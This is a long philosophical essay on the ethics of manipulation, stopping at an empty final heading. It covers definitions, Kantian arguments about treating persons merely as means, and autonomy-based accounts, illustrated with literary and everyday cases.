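# Why manipulation is wrong: respect for persons and the charge of using someone as a tool

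## What manipulation is and what a theory of its wrongness must explain

Manipulation is influence on what a person believes, feels or chooses by means other than force, coercion or plain rational persuasion. Examples include guilt trips, flattery with a purpose, peer pressure, nagging and gaslighting, in which someone makes another person doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on his. Accusing someone of manipulation is usually a moral criticism, and philosophers have tried to explain what that criticism amounts to. One answer, rooted in Immanuel Kant's ethics, is that the manipulator uses someone as a tool and so fails to respect her as a person. There are rival answers, and how plausible this one seems depends partly on how one defines manipulation.

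The philosophical literature on manipulation is fairly young. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle found it surprising that philosophers had written so little about a wrong that ordinarily decent people commit against their friends and relatives all the time. Much of the early interest came from medical ethics, where many writers hold that a patient's consent is not valid if someone manipulated her into giving it. More writers came to the subject through advertising and through "nudges", the small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards a better option. Online platforms are the latest source of interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys the field. Noggle wrote that entry too and revised it in March 2026, and he is a party to several of the disputes it covers.

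### Coercion, lying and rational persuasion

Patrick Todd's *Manipulation* (2013) begins with two men who want money from a woman called Valerie. Cody coerces her by threatening to kill her if she doesn't hand it over. Rick, who works for a charity, uses rational persuasion. He offers what he takes to be good moral reasons to help people in need and leaves her to assess them. Neither man manipulates Valerie, but someone who played on her guilt about her new coat until she gave money would be manipulating her.

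Coercion usually happens in the open, because a threat works only if its target notices it. In *Manipulation* (2025), Cass Sunstein defines coercion as the threat or use of force, but he is willing to apply the term to an employer who will fire anyone who refuses to work on Saturdays. How broadly the term applies matters, because a friend who threatens to sulk is also making a threat. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, two early writers on the subject, limited coercion to incentives so strong that one could not reasonably expect any rational person to resist them, and a threat to sulk is much weaker than that.

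Sunstein, following Arnold Isenberg, defines a lie as a statement that the speaker does not believe, made with the intention that someone else believe it. Deception is broader because it can also be done with true statements. For example, a man deceives a buyer if he stresses that his house has needed no repairs for ten years when he knows that it will need plenty in the next six months. Manipulation can occur without lying or deception. In one of Noggle's examples, Satan tries to manipulate Christ, who is fasting in the wilderness, by truthfully reminding him that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread.

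Philosophers disagree about whether every lie manipulates. Noggle holds that it does, but Todd has doubts. He adapts a case from Joel Rudinow, whose 1978 paper was one of the first on manipulation. When travellers ask a man at a fork in the road the way to Pinsk, he sends them to Minsk, because he gets a dollar for every car that ends up there. He has duped them, but "manipulated" sounds wrong to Todd, perhaps because the trick doesn't require him to know anything in particular about them.

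Rudinow also described a malingerer who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward. He stages a suicide attempt in front of a police officer, who believes it and takes him to the hospital. The psychiatrist there is not fooled, but the rules require her to admit anyone the police bring in as suicidal. The malingerer has tampered with the officer's beliefs but has only changed the psychiatrist's options. Complaints about disrespect mostly concern the kind of influence he has on the officer. Noggle prefers to call the other kind "maneuvering", and compares the difference to that between riding a horse and herding cattle.

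The word "manipulation" is also used in a separate debate about free will. Philosophers imagine neuroscientists who secretly put a chip in Jones's brain and use it to give him the desire to rob a store, along with the desire to have that desire. Jones then robs the store, acting on a will that he wants to have, and the question is whether he is responsible. Some philosophers argue that if determinism is true, so that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything anyone does, then everyone is in much the same position as Jones. In extreme versions, the scientists reprogram most or all of a mind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "global manipulation" to distinguish it from the ordinary kind. Todd adds that the neuroscientists are not being *manipulative* in the way a manipulative colleague is. They have no relationship with Jones and stand to him roughly as an engineer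 stands to a control panel. The literature on why manipulation is wrong is about the ordinary kind.

### Two questions

Which influences are manipulative, and why is manipulation wrong when it is wrong? Noggle calls these the identification question and the evaluation question. An answer to one limits the answers open to the other. For example, if manipulation is every influence other than coercion and rational persuasion, and manipulation is always wrong, then people may influence each other only through rational persuasion or legitimate coercion, which hardly anyone would accept.

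Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King nevertheless used something close to the broad definition in their 1986 history of informed consent, and it became the usual scheme in bioethics. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, objected that by this standard a professor manipulates her students when she offers extra credit for attending a lecture, and a husband manipulates his wife when he compliments her to cheer her up. She proposed dropping the word and asking how each influence affects the person's autonomy and the relationship between the two people. One can accept her objection and still keep the word. "Neither force, nor coercion, nor plain rational persuasion" roughly marks out where manipulation is found, but it also covers some innocent influences.

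Allen Wood has argued against building wrongness into the definition of manipulation, as we do when we define murder as wrongful homicide. In his view, moral argument should point to facts about a situation that give us reason to condemn it, and a word that already implies condemnation does not identify those facts. Sunstein also prefers to define manipulation before judging it. He thinks a manipulative act might be good, as when a doctor manipulates a patient to reduce a serious risk to her health.

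Sunstein nevertheless acknowledges that his own definitions contain something like an explanation of the wrong. His working definition, according to the abstract of his opening chapter, *Defining Manipulation* (2025), is that manipulation is influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". This may be harmless in a book about law and policy, but it is a real difficulty for the dispute about respect, because anyone who starts from this definition has already decided that manipulation is disrespectful and cannot then present the disrespect as a finding.

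### Three families of definition

Many writers describe manipulation as influence that bypasses the target's reason, but this description fits few cases. Subliminal advertising would fit if it worked as people imagine, with a message too brief to notice sending someone out to buy a Coke without deliberating. But a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone does not bypass their reasoning, and if anything gives them something extra to reason about.

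Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a weaker version in 2019, on which manipulation is hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This covers many more cases, such as the surgeon who quotes a 90 percent survival rate instead of the equivalent death rate because patients then agree to the operation more often. But the teenager is a counterexample here too, because his parents know what he is doing and what he wants. Michael Klenk points out more generally, in *(Online) Manipulation*, that manipulation is sometimes overt. Widening the definition to cover every non-rational influence would include the teenager, but it would also wrongly include many other people, such as Todd's man who puts on cologne before a date. He hopes that his date will feel attracted to him without having reflected on whether she should, and few people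 would call him a manipulator for it.

On more recent accounts of this kind, manipulation impairs the target's reasoning without necessarily bypassing it. The manipulator interferes with her efforts to respond to the reasons she has. This looks more promising, though its defenders need to say whether they mean the reasons that really apply to her, the ones she believes she has, or the ones that concern her own interests.

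A second family of theories treats manipulation as trickery, of which deception is one kind. Noggle gives a careful version in a 1996 paper, where he argues that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals. A belief should be true, and a person should attend to it when it is relevant. Her desires should match what she thinks she has most reason to do. An emotion should suit the situation. To act manipulatively is to try to make someone fall short of these ideals. Suppose that Peter, Paul and Mary have planned a picnic and Mary has to cancel. Peter has reason to be a little sad. Paul, who dislikes Mary and wants Peter to dislike her too, provokes him into being angry with her. Paul may not have lied, but he has tried to make Peter feel an emotion that Paul knows doesn't suit the situation.

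Noggle measures the shortfall by the *influencer's* view of what is ideal for the target, just as we call someone a liar for saying what he himself believes is false. The same technique can therefore be manipulation when one person uses it and honest persuasion when another does. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail, so that a listener will feel as sad as the speaker thinks the facts deserve, is not manipulating the listener. Noggle also accepts the awkward consequence that a racist who stirs up fears he sincerely shares is not a manipulator, though we may criticize him on other grounds.

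Nagging is hard for the trickery view to explain, because a teenager can nag his parents for a phone without giving them a false belief or an unsuitable feeling. They may correctly judge that giving him one is worth it for some peace. Noggle has a reply for similar cases. When Hansel sulks because it is Gretel's turn to choose the restaurant and she wants Lebanese food, he is trying to distort her thinking by making her give his wish for Chinese food more weight than she should. But this reply works only if that is his aim. If he expects Gretel to see the situation accurately and give in because the evening will otherwise be miserable, he isn't trying to distort her judgment, yet most people would still call the sulk manipulative.

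A third family of views therefore treats manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a physician who lets a patient see that he will be upset if the patient does not take a drug. The patient is not convinced that he should take it, but does so to stay on good terms with the physician. This case fits the pressure view as well as the picnic case fits the trickery view. But the pressure view cannot account for the picnic case, because Paul manipulates Peter without putting any pressure on him. Most writers who discuss pressure, however, claim only that it is one way to manipulate.

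The obvious move is to join the two, as Rudinow did in 1978 when he defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This definition covers many more cases but doesn't explain why we should have one word for both things. Some philosophers conclude that there is no definition to find. Todd thinks it plausible that the cases share only a family resemblance, and Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, lists ten criteria, none of them necessary. Others suspect the same but carry on anyway. That seems sensible for anyone mainly interested in why manipulation is wrong, since they can test a theory of its wrongness on cases that nearly everyone classes as manipulation. But it leaves the worry that, if manipulation is really several things, it may be wrong for several reasons.

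### Absolute, pro tanto and prima facie wrongness

The police have captured a woman who has hidden a bomb in a city. She means to say nothing until it goes off. An interrogator manipulates her into revealing where it is. Did he do anything wrong?

If manipulation is *absolutely* wrong, he acted wrongly no matter how many people he saved. Like Kant's notorious position on lying, this view has few defenders. If manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, his manipulating her always counts against what he did, but stronger reasons can outweigh it, and here the lives in the city do. If it is *prima facie* wrong, we should presume that it is wrong, but in some circumstances the presumption fails and there is nothing wrong with it at all. One might think the presumption fails when the person being manipulated is trying to commit mass murder.

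The last two views both allow the interrogator to manipulate, but they differ if he could have learned the location just as quickly by honest means. If manipulation is pro tanto wrong, he had a moral reason to use the honest means, whereas he had no such reason if the presumption that manipulation is wrong has failed.

Marcia Baron has defended a combination of the two, and Noggle thinks something like it may be the most plausible position. The presumption fails in some settings where nobody has a complaint, such as a play that works on its audience's emotions or a feint in a match. Where the presumption holds, manipulation is still only pro tanto wrong, and other considerations may outweigh its wrongness. Writers do not use these labels uniformly. Todd calls manipulation prima facie wrong when he means that it needs an excuse or justification, which is closer to what others mean by pro tanto.

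### Why harm is not the whole explanation

The most obvious explanation of why manipulation is wrong is that it often harms people. In another of Noggle's examples, a swindler poses as a police officer investigating a dishonest bank teller, gets his victim to withdraw her life savings, and disappears with the money. Her loss is enough to show what is wrong with this, without a theory of respect.

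But some manipulation leaves its target better off, and the manipulator may intend that result. Philosophers call this paternalistic manipulation. Take the surgeon who quotes the survival rate because she knows how it will affect the patient's decision, and suppose she is right and the operation goes well. If manipulation could be wrong only because of harm, she would have done nothing wrong, not even a pro tanto wrong that the benefit outweighs. Yet people who object to such nudges do not withdraw the objection when they learn that the patient did well. They think the surgeon should have presented the choice more straightforwardly.

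Manipulation sometimes does hidden harm, above all the loss of trust if the patient finds out, and a defender of the harm explanation might point to this. But the objection does not seem to be about such harm, since it applies just as much to a patient who never finds out. This argument rests on a judgment about cases, which someone who holds that only people's welfare matters morally can refuse to make. Noggle, however, knows of hardly any defence of the claim that manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it harms its target. The more common view is that manipulation is worse when it causes harm, but that something else is also wrong with it.

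### Four cases

Whatever that something is, a theory of it has to cope with examples as unlike each other as these four.

In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago poses as Othello's friend while planning to ruin him. He uses hints, suggestive questions and a misplaced handkerchief to convince Othello that his wife, Desdemona, has been unfaithful. He then feeds Othello's jealousy until Othello murders her.

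In an example from Sunstein, a father wants his adult child to visit him in a remote part of California. He mentions that he raised the child for all those years, that it wasn't always much fun, and that he may not have long to live. We can add that the child sees clearly what the father is doing.

A woman decides, on her own judgment and by her own values, to leave an abusive partner. Later she is tempted to go back to him. A friend manipulates her into staying away, for her sake and in line with her earlier decision.

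The philosopher Sarah Buss thinks that manipulation is common in human dealings and often benign. Her best-known example is courtship. A man who wants a woman to fall in love with him plans what to wear, when to compliment her and how eager to seem. She enjoys being with him and would not prefer that he simply state his merits.

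## What it means to treat a person as a tool

People who complain of manipulation often say that someone used them or pushed their buttons. Philosophers who take the complaint seriously usually trace it to a principle in Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that they call the Formula of Humanity. It requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". "Humanity" here is roughly a person's capacity to set goals and pursue them rationally. Kant thought anyone who treats a person merely as a means acts wrongly, whatever good comes of it.

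### Innocent use

The word "merely" matters because people use each other all the time. A taxi passenger uses the driver to get across town, and the driver uses the passenger to earn a living, but neither has reason to complain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* describes Samuel Kerstein's morally neutral account of using someone. One person uses another if he intentionally does something to or with her to achieve an end of his, and intends her presence or participation to help. An usher who shoves a spectator aside to reach a child about to fall from a balcony doesn't use the spectator, who is just in the way.

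A manipulator nearly always uses his target in Kerstein's sense, since he wants her to believe, feel or decide something. The dispute is over whether he *merely* uses her, and Kant says little about what that involves. Most later tests for merely using someone come from one passage, about a man who borrows money on a promise he doesn't mean to keep. Kant says the lender cannot possibly agree to this treatment, and so cannot share the end it serves. Some philosophers base their test on agreement, and others on sharing the end.

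We can apply these tests to the father who uses a guilt trip to get his adult child, say a daughter, to visit him in California.

### Tests of consent

On the simplest test, which goes back to Robert Nozick and T. M. Scanlon, someone uses another person merely as a means if that person has not actually consented to being used. In Pauline Kleingeld's version, the user avoids this only if he makes his use of the other person conditional, as a matter of principle, on her genuine consent to that particular use.

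Whether the father passes this test depends on what his daughter has to consent to. If it is the visit, he passes, because she consents when she agrees to come. If it is his playing on her guilt, he fails, because he did that without her consent. But a father who said plainly that he missed her and hoped she would come would fail in the same way, because nobody asks permission before making a request. The test also has trouble with a physician who enters an unconscious emergency patient in a study because the experimental treatment is the patient's only chance. He hasn't consented, yet it seems wrong to say that she treats him merely as a means.

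Onora O'Neill asks whether the other person *could* consent, which she thinks is possible only if refusing would stop the use. This rules out deception and coercion. A customer can't refuse to let a repairman lie to her about her refrigerator, because she doesn't know that he is lying. A mugger's victim can refuse, but the mugger will take his money anyway. The father passes this test, because his daughter knows what he is doing and can prevent the visit by saying no. One might object that she can't refuse the guilt itself, which she feels as soon as he speaks, but nobody can refuse to have heard a good argument either.

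If the daughter had taken his remarks for idle reminiscence, he would fail O'Neill's test. The test therefore works well for Iago and for hidden influence generally, but poorly for manipulation that the target can see. Critics also think that some innocent people fail it. For example, a passerby who gives CPR to a collapsed jogger does something the jogger cannot consent to. One can repair the test by blaming only those who *make* the other person unable to consent, but a man who lies to his sister-in-law to keep his wife's birthday party a surprise would still fail. Some philosophers accept that result and others find it absurd.

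### Tests of shared ends

Thomas Hill takes the claim that the lender *cannot* share the borrower's end to mean that sharing it is logically impossible. Part of lending money is expecting it back, so nobody can make a loan and at the same time aim never to see the money again. The father passes this test because his end is a visit, which his daughter could easily want too. A mugger who demands $100 perhaps passes as well, since it is logically possible that his victim was already planning to give him $100.

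Christine Korsgaard offers a less demanding reading, on which one person cannot share another's end if the other's way of acting prevents her from choosing whether to contribute to it. The borrower's false promise hides what he is after, so the lender never gets to choose. The daughter can still choose, because her father has made refusing unpleasant but not impossible. The usual counterexample is a party of lost hikers who secretly follow a stranger down a mountain because they are too embarrassed to ask him the way. They prevent him from choosing whether to help, but it is hard to believe that they wrong him.

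On another reading, a person cannot share an end if sharing it would be practically irrational. The lender has rent to pay, and he could not rationally aim both to pay it and to lose the money. He also wouldn't give up paying the rent even if he knew everything that would follow from the borrower's success. Whether the father treats his daughter merely as a means then depends on her other plans. Suppose she has promised her only free week to her own children, and would keep that promise even if she fully understood how much a visit would mean to him. Then she cannot share his end, and he treats her merely as a means. If she would change her plans once she understood, she can share it.

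This test comes closer than the others to what seems wrong with a guilt trip, because it picks out guilt that moves someone further than the facts would have. But it depends only on the goal, not on how anyone pursues it, so a father who made an honest case for the visit to a daughter with the same plans would fail it too. So would a tennis player who fairly tries to finish the year ahead of a rival with the same ambition.

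The father passes most of these tests for using a person merely as a means, so one could conclude that an open guilt trip is not wrong in this way. It could still be wrong in another way, because Kant never claimed that avoiding treating anyone merely as a means is enough to act rightly. Someone who shows contempt for another person may not be using that person at all, but in Kant's view still fails to treat them as an end. Allen Wood and some other Kantians consider the requirement to treat people as ends, the positive half of Kant's formula, much more important than the negative half.

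### Reasons as levers

In a 1980 essay on the Formula of Humanity, Hill found in Kant's discussion of respect the idea that we should try to reason with other people and not manipulate them by non-rational techniques. On this view, the daughter can complain that her father manipulated her when he should have reasoned with her, whether or not she could have refused.

In a 1995 paper on manipulation in politics, Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". He judges a reason by whether it will move his target, and a bad reason may move her as well as a good one, or better. Noggle similarly writes that manipulators adjust people's "psychological levers", meaning their beliefs, desires and emotions. But he thinks Mills's account fits some manipulation badly, because someone who tempts or sulks may have given up offering reasons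 at all.

Mills also held that a manipulator passes off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with her remark about levers. If a manipulator cares only about whether a reason works, he will use a good reason whenever it works better. Gorin imagines a man who plans to tell someone an outrageous lie in two months. To prepare her for it, he spends that time giving her sensible advice, sound arguments and claims she can easily check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks he was manipulating her throughout, although every reason he gave her was a good one. If that is right, the tool charge should rest on Mills's remark about levers and leave out the claim about bad reasons.

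### The argument in steps

Put together, Mills's description and Hill's duty give an argument that starts from how a manipulator selects what to say:

1. A manipulator selects what he says or does to his target only by whether it will produce the response he wants, and not by whether it helps her to see what reason she has to respond that way.
2. To select inputs only by the response they will produce is to operate something as one operates an instrument.
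3. So a manipulator treats his target, in this respect, as an instrument.
4. A person can assess reasons and decide in the light of them, and anyone who sets out to influence her decisions owes it to her to engage that capacity by reasoning with her.
5. Someone who operates her as an instrument does not give her what he owes her.
6. So a manipulator wrongs his target.

The conclusion is best read as a claim about a pro tanto wrong, since the argument doesn't rule out stronger reasons in favor of the act.

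The word "only" in the first premise excludes some people who choose their words for effect. A charity worker describing a famine may choose the more vivid of two true descriptions because it will have more effect. But if he would refuse to use one that exaggerated the suffering, effect is not his only standard, and the premise isn't true of him. The premise is true of the surgeon who quotes the survival rate to get her patient to agree. She believes that the patient has good reason to have the operation, but that is not why she quotes the survival rate rather than the death rate, which contains the same information.

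Someone who thinks that only welfare matters will reject premise 4, the moral premise. Others accept that we owe people respect but deny that manipulators necessarily fail to show it. Cohen, for example, denies that manipulation objectifies people.

A further objection is that the argument may show only that manipulators have a bad attitude. Derek Parfit took the "merely" in "merely as a means" literally. On his rough definition, we treat someone merely as a means if we use her while regarding her as a tool and ignoring her well-being and moral claims. He imagined a gangster who sees the barista selling him coffee this way and pays only because it is easier than robbing her. The gangster's attitude is appalling, but he doesn't seem to wrong her by buying a coffee. Similarly, a man who gives good advice for a bad purpose may not wrong the person he advises.

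One difference is that the person who takes the advice relies on how the adviser selected it. We usually take a friend's recommendation as a sign that he thinks the thing worth recommending, whereas the barista relies only on the gangster's money. This seems a fair reply, though it brings the wrong in Gorin's case close to deception. The father's case needs a different answer, because his daughter isn't relying on him to be impartial. His attitude shows in his dwelling on the thankless years *because* it will sting. A father trying to reason with her would have said something else. The objection is therefore strongest where a manipulator happens to say exactly what an honest adviser would have said, and nobody was relying on his honesty.

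### Three complaints about being a tool

In *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, Tom has to whitewash a fence on a day when he would rather be with his friends. He pretends to enjoy the job so much that they pay him to let them do it. Patricia Greenspan opens a 2003 paper on manipulation with this scene, observing that the trick does no harm and that some people would dismiss any complaint about it. If the friends did complain that Tom had used them as tools, they could mean at least three things.

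Tom's friends could object to how he influenced them. He put on a show of enthusiasm because enthusiasm is catching, and it gave them no information about whether whitewashing was worth their time. This is the *method reading* of the tool charge, which the numbered argument supports. They could also object that they ended up doing his chore, which is the *purpose reading*. Greenspan states it in Kantian terms when she says that manipulators use people as means only to the extent that their tactics serve optional ends that the target doesn't share. Finally, they could object that he settled what they would aim at, since they had their own plans for the day and by the afternoon were doing what he had planned for them. This is the *goal-control reading*. Scanlon has something like this in mind when he says that people have strong reason not to want others to co-opt their planning.

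All three complaints apply in Tom's case, which helps to explain why the one word "tool" covers them. In other cases only some of them apply. The stranger on the mountain serves the purposes of the hikers who follow him, but they don't influence him at all. A person can therefore serve someone else's purposes without being manipulated, so the purpose reading needs a further condition about influence.

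The purpose reading can also miss manipulation, as in the case of the woman whose friend manipulates her into staying away from an abusive partner. We can suppose that the friend tells her, with no reason to believe it, that everyone they know will despise her if she returns. The woman is not serving the friend's ends in any ordinary sense. Staying away was her own earlier decision and is good for her, so on the simplest version of the purpose reading she has no complaint.

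On the method reading, she does have one. The friend chose the remark because it would work, and would have chosen a different one if it had seemed likely to work better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation says it is plausible that the friend does nothing wrong on balance, but also that an honest way of helping would have been morally preferable. If so, the remark is pro tanto wrong, and the method reading explains why.

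Defenders of the purpose reading can say that the friend has an end too, that the woman stay away, and uses her own decision to achieve it. Kerstein's account of using supports this reply, since it implies that even a physician who treats a patient to save his life is using him. Parfit found this implausible, but Renzo takes a similar line in his version of the Kantian charge, which holds that a paternalistic manipulator still imposes an end of his own. This reply saves the purpose reading but makes it less straightforward, because the original complaint was that the manipulator had put the target to work for him, and the friend has not done that to the woman.

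Her case is less clear on the goal-control reading. She set the goal of leaving, so the friend arguably only held her to it. But people are entitled to reconsider their decisions, and when she began to reconsider this one, the friend made it for her.

### Who settles a person's goals

Teachers, friends and parents also shape what people aim at. A student who had never thought of becoming a historian may leave a good teacher's class wanting to be one. Few people would say that the teacher had taken charge of her life, even if he had hoped to give her that ambition. The standard also cannot be freedom from influence, because, as Greenspan notes, even the reasons we call our own include many small, unreflective accommodations to other people.

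Greenspan says the difference is that the manipulator decides to exploit those habits for an end of his own. She thinks that in serious cases you can reasonably resent someone who arranges your choices this way even if you generally share his end, so long as you have not endorsed it on this occasion. She also considers the idea that manipulation is justified only when the target would endorse the process as well as the result. Her example is a teacher who feigns uncritical enthusiasm for his subject and keeps quiet about problems that might put beginners off. His students might well endorse this afterwards, and we do give teachers some authority to motivate us. But their later endorsement is weak evidence, because a student he has turned into a historian will probably be glad he did it.

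The goal-control reading seems to need the method reading to tell a manipulator from a persistent friend. Perhaps an influencer controls someone's goal when he doesn't leave the outcome open. An ordinary teacher shows a student what he loves about history and accepts it if she isn't interested. Another teacher has decided that she *will* be a historian, so he tries flattery, then shame, and keeps going until something works. He settles her goal in a way that the first teacher doesn't. But a friend who wants a smoker to quit can be just as determined, and can keep coming back with more evidence. He differs from the second teacher because the smoker can reject his evidence if it is bad, so her judgment still decides what happens. That is a difference in how he influences her.

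The charge of using someone as a tool may still help explain why some manipulation is worse than other manipulation. In another of Greenspan's examples, psychology students condition their behaviourist professor to move out of his favourite corner of the room. They choose their responses purely for effect, yet Greenspan finds the trick unobjectionable in itself. It matters very little where he stands. If they had used the same technique to steer him out of his career, he would have a serious grievance. Young children are a special case, because parents have to settle some goals for them, such as learning to read, before the children can judge for themselves. That justification weakens as a child grows up.

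### Appeals to feeling

The encyclopedia's entry on manipulation raises a worry about borrowing from Kant in this way. His picture of rational agency appears to be highly intellectual. If respecting someone means treating her as that kind of reasoner, then the only respectful way to influence her may be argument that makes no appeal to emotion. Hardly anyone believes this. For example, people appeal to the Golden Rule by asking someone to imagine how it would feel to be in the other person's place, and it would be strange to call that manipulation.

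But the numbered argument does not depend on Kant's picture. It requires that influence help the target see what reasons she has, and emotions can do this. Noggle, drawing on Ronald de Sousa's work, holds that emotions make important things stand out. Fear makes us attend to the tornado coming towards us. A vivid description of starving children can work in the same way. The listener may learn nothing new, but she notices a reason she had been neglecting.

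An appeal to emotion can therefore give someone reasons, or make her aware of them, when the feeling rests on something true, that truth bears on her decision, and the feeling is about as strong as the facts warrant. It can fail any of these conditions. Iago's appeal to jealousy fails the first, because Desdemona has not been unfaithful. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is afraid of losing her job. Her partner Jack reminds her of the layoffs while they are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, hoping she will be too anxious to stand up to him. His appeal fails the second condition, because Jill's fear may be reasonable but has nothing to do with which family they should visit.

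The father may not have long to live, which is an excellent reason for his daughter to visit him soon, and it would be odd for him not to mention it. If she has in fact neglected him, some guilt is appropriate too. His remark that raising her wasn't always much fun is harder to defend, because it implies that she owes him for her childhood and encourages more guilt than the facts justify. Reasonable people will disagree about how much guilt is too much, and therefore about some guilt trips. Noggle doubts that there is any objective standard for the right amount of guilt.

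A person can arouse a fitting emotion in others without reasoning with them. Gorin describes officials who frighten the public to pass a law that will tighten their grip on power. Frightened citizens are likely to give safety more weight than it deserves. But if the danger were real and the law a sensible response to it, the citizens' fear would direct them to good reasons. The officials, who would have spread that fear in any case, would still be using it as a tool to get their law passed.

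Some feelings, probably including attraction, don't depend on reasons. A man who puts on cologne before a date can hardly be accused of making his date feel something the facts don't support, yet he chose the cologne purely for its effect. On a strict method reading, he treats her as a tool. Defenders of the reading can restrict it to influence that replaces a judgment the target needs to make. But choosing a partner is among the more important judgments people make, so Buss's example of courtship remains awkward for them.

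## The view that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy

Someone who finds out that she has been manipulated may complain that the choice wasn't really hers, rather than that she was used as a tool. On the view behind this complaint, manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, a person's capacity to govern her life by her own values and judgment. This is probably the most common explanation of why manipulation is wrong. Medical ethicists rely on it when they hold that manipulation invalidates consent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that writers assume it even more often than they state it. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein objects both that manipulation fails to respect people's autonomy and that it affronts their dignity.

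Joseph Raz gave the view a well-known form in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). For Raz, an autonomous person is part author of his own life. Coercion interferes with this by taking away options. Manipulation leaves the options alone but perverts the way a person reaches decisions, forms preferences or adopts goals. For example, Othello could still have questioned Desdemona properly or left her, but Iago corrupted the way Othello decided what to do.

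Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, explains Raz's three conditions of autonomy. A person needs certain mental abilities (such as the ability to plan), an adequate range of options, and independence. Independence seems to amount to the absence of coercion and manipulation, because both subject one person's will to another's. Two people may face exactly the same choice, one because of natural conditions and the other because someone interfered on purpose. Raz thinks the deliberate interference always invades autonomy, but the natural conditions need not.

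This account makes freedom from manipulation part of what autonomy is, so, like Sunstein's definition of manipulation, it comes close to assuming its answer, and we still don't know what is wrong with manipulation. Raz's remark about subjecting someone's will adds something, but it sounds like the goal-control reading of the tool charge. For a separate explanation, we need to know what a manipulator damages in his target.

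### Cave on concerns and other motives

Eric Cave offers an answer for one kind of manipulation, which he calls motive manipulation. He distinguishes a person's *concerns*, the things she consciously favours, from motives that move her without her awareness. In motive manipulation, someone uses one of these unconscious motives, without force, threats or fraud, to get her to act differently from how her concerns would have led her to act. In Cave's example, a man has grudgingly agreed to see a play. Halfway to the theatre he sets off his companion's half-buried compulsion to check the stove, and they miss the opening.

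Cave thinks this violates his principle of Modest Autonomy, that we should not threaten other people's capacity to manage their concerns. Managing concerns includes taking on new ones, dropping or reordering old ones, and trying to act on them. The principle protects this capacity, but not success in satisfying the concerns. Someone who opens a hot dog stand across the street from a thriving one may frustrate its owner's concern for profit, but the owner can still decide how much profit matters to her and what to do about it.

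The companion is in a worse position. If she had been weighing the play against a quiet evening at home, she could have asked herself which mattered more and changed her mind. She can't do that with a motive she doesn't know is at work. Once the man has triggered it, she may act against what she still most wants, or her priorities may change without her having seen a reason to change them. Cave worries that this can produce conflicts between a person's motives, and that some of these conflicts could be crippling. Missing one opening would hardly do that much harm, but someone who could never tell whether her own concerns were moving her would have little control over her life.

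Modest Autonomy leaves out much of what people call manipulation. It does not cover Iago's fraud, and it does not cover Jack, who mentions the layoffs to Jill to win an argument about the holidays, because he appeals to a fear she is well aware of. Cave accepts that his principle does not condemn appeals to irrelevant concerns, and that if they are wrong, some other principle must explain why. Modest Autonomy probably does not condemn the father's guilt trip either, because his daughter knows that she feels guilty and why.

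Cave (2014), in *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation*, restates the principle to protect the capacity to manage one's *motives* by reflecting on them. His main example comes from a book about pickup artists. One of them asks a waitress questions that revive old feelings of attraction, links those feelings to particular gestures and touches, and then uses the gestures to attach the feelings to himself. Whether or not this would work, he is trying to change what she wants without giving her any beliefs, true or false. His method leaves no room for her to change what she wants in response to reasons, or even apparent reasons.

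Lies and exaggerations supply apparent reasons, so they don't violate the new principle. This helps Cave with Buss's example of courtship, since a suitor who feigns interest in dull stories gives the other person an apparent reason to like him. But it also excludes cases that Cave finds troubling. In one, Pat has doubts about staying with Sam and resolves to abstain from sex for a month in order to think. Sam turns on the charm and keeps touching Pat until desire overwhelms the resolution. Cave admits that his principle doesn't explain what is wrong here, because Sam only strengthened a desire that Pat already had. He concludes that we probably need several explanations, including his.

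### When is a desire a person's own?

Whether manipulation undermines autonomy depends largely on what autonomy is. If autonomy is only the ability to choose among one's options, most manipulation leaves it intact, which is Buss's objection to this view. The autonomy explanation needs a theory in which a person can make a choice that is not fully her own.

One family of theories, associated with Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, holds that a desire is a person's own if she endorses it on reflection. On this view, a smoker's craving for a cigarette is not fully her own if she wants to be rid of it. In a 1982 defence of advertising, Robert Arrington pointed out that he accepted most of the desires that advertising gave him, and went back to buy the same products without regret. A simple endorsement theory would count those desires as his own.

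But a thorough enough manipulator could produce the endorsement as well. A cult might make a recruit want to hand over her savings and also convince her that this is an admirable thing to want. Her desires and beliefs would be consistent, but few people would call her autonomous. Many philosophers have therefore added a condition about how the desire arose.

A demanding version of that condition requires a person to have acquired her motives through a rational and self-aware process. Few people acquired their taste in music that way. Cave prefers an undemanding version, which requires only that other people have not imposed a motive on her in a way that evades or overwhelms her capacity to manage her motives. One might object that families and circumstances do this to all of us from infancy, so it is odd to worry about a few more cases. Cave answers that we distinguish between drowning by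 accident and drowning because someone planned it, even though the victim dies either way.

A condition on desires still won't explain every familiar case. Someone who manipulates by giving false information may leave his target's values unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a defender could widen autonomy to include a person's ability to achieve the ends she has chosen, which false beliefs can damage. On this wider definition, Iago does undermine Othello's autonomy. But an honest mistake on a road map also reduces a driver's autonomy, so a loss of autonomy can't by itself show that anyone has wronged her. The defender needs something like Raz's distinction between deliberate interference and bad luck.

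### Advertising that people would accept

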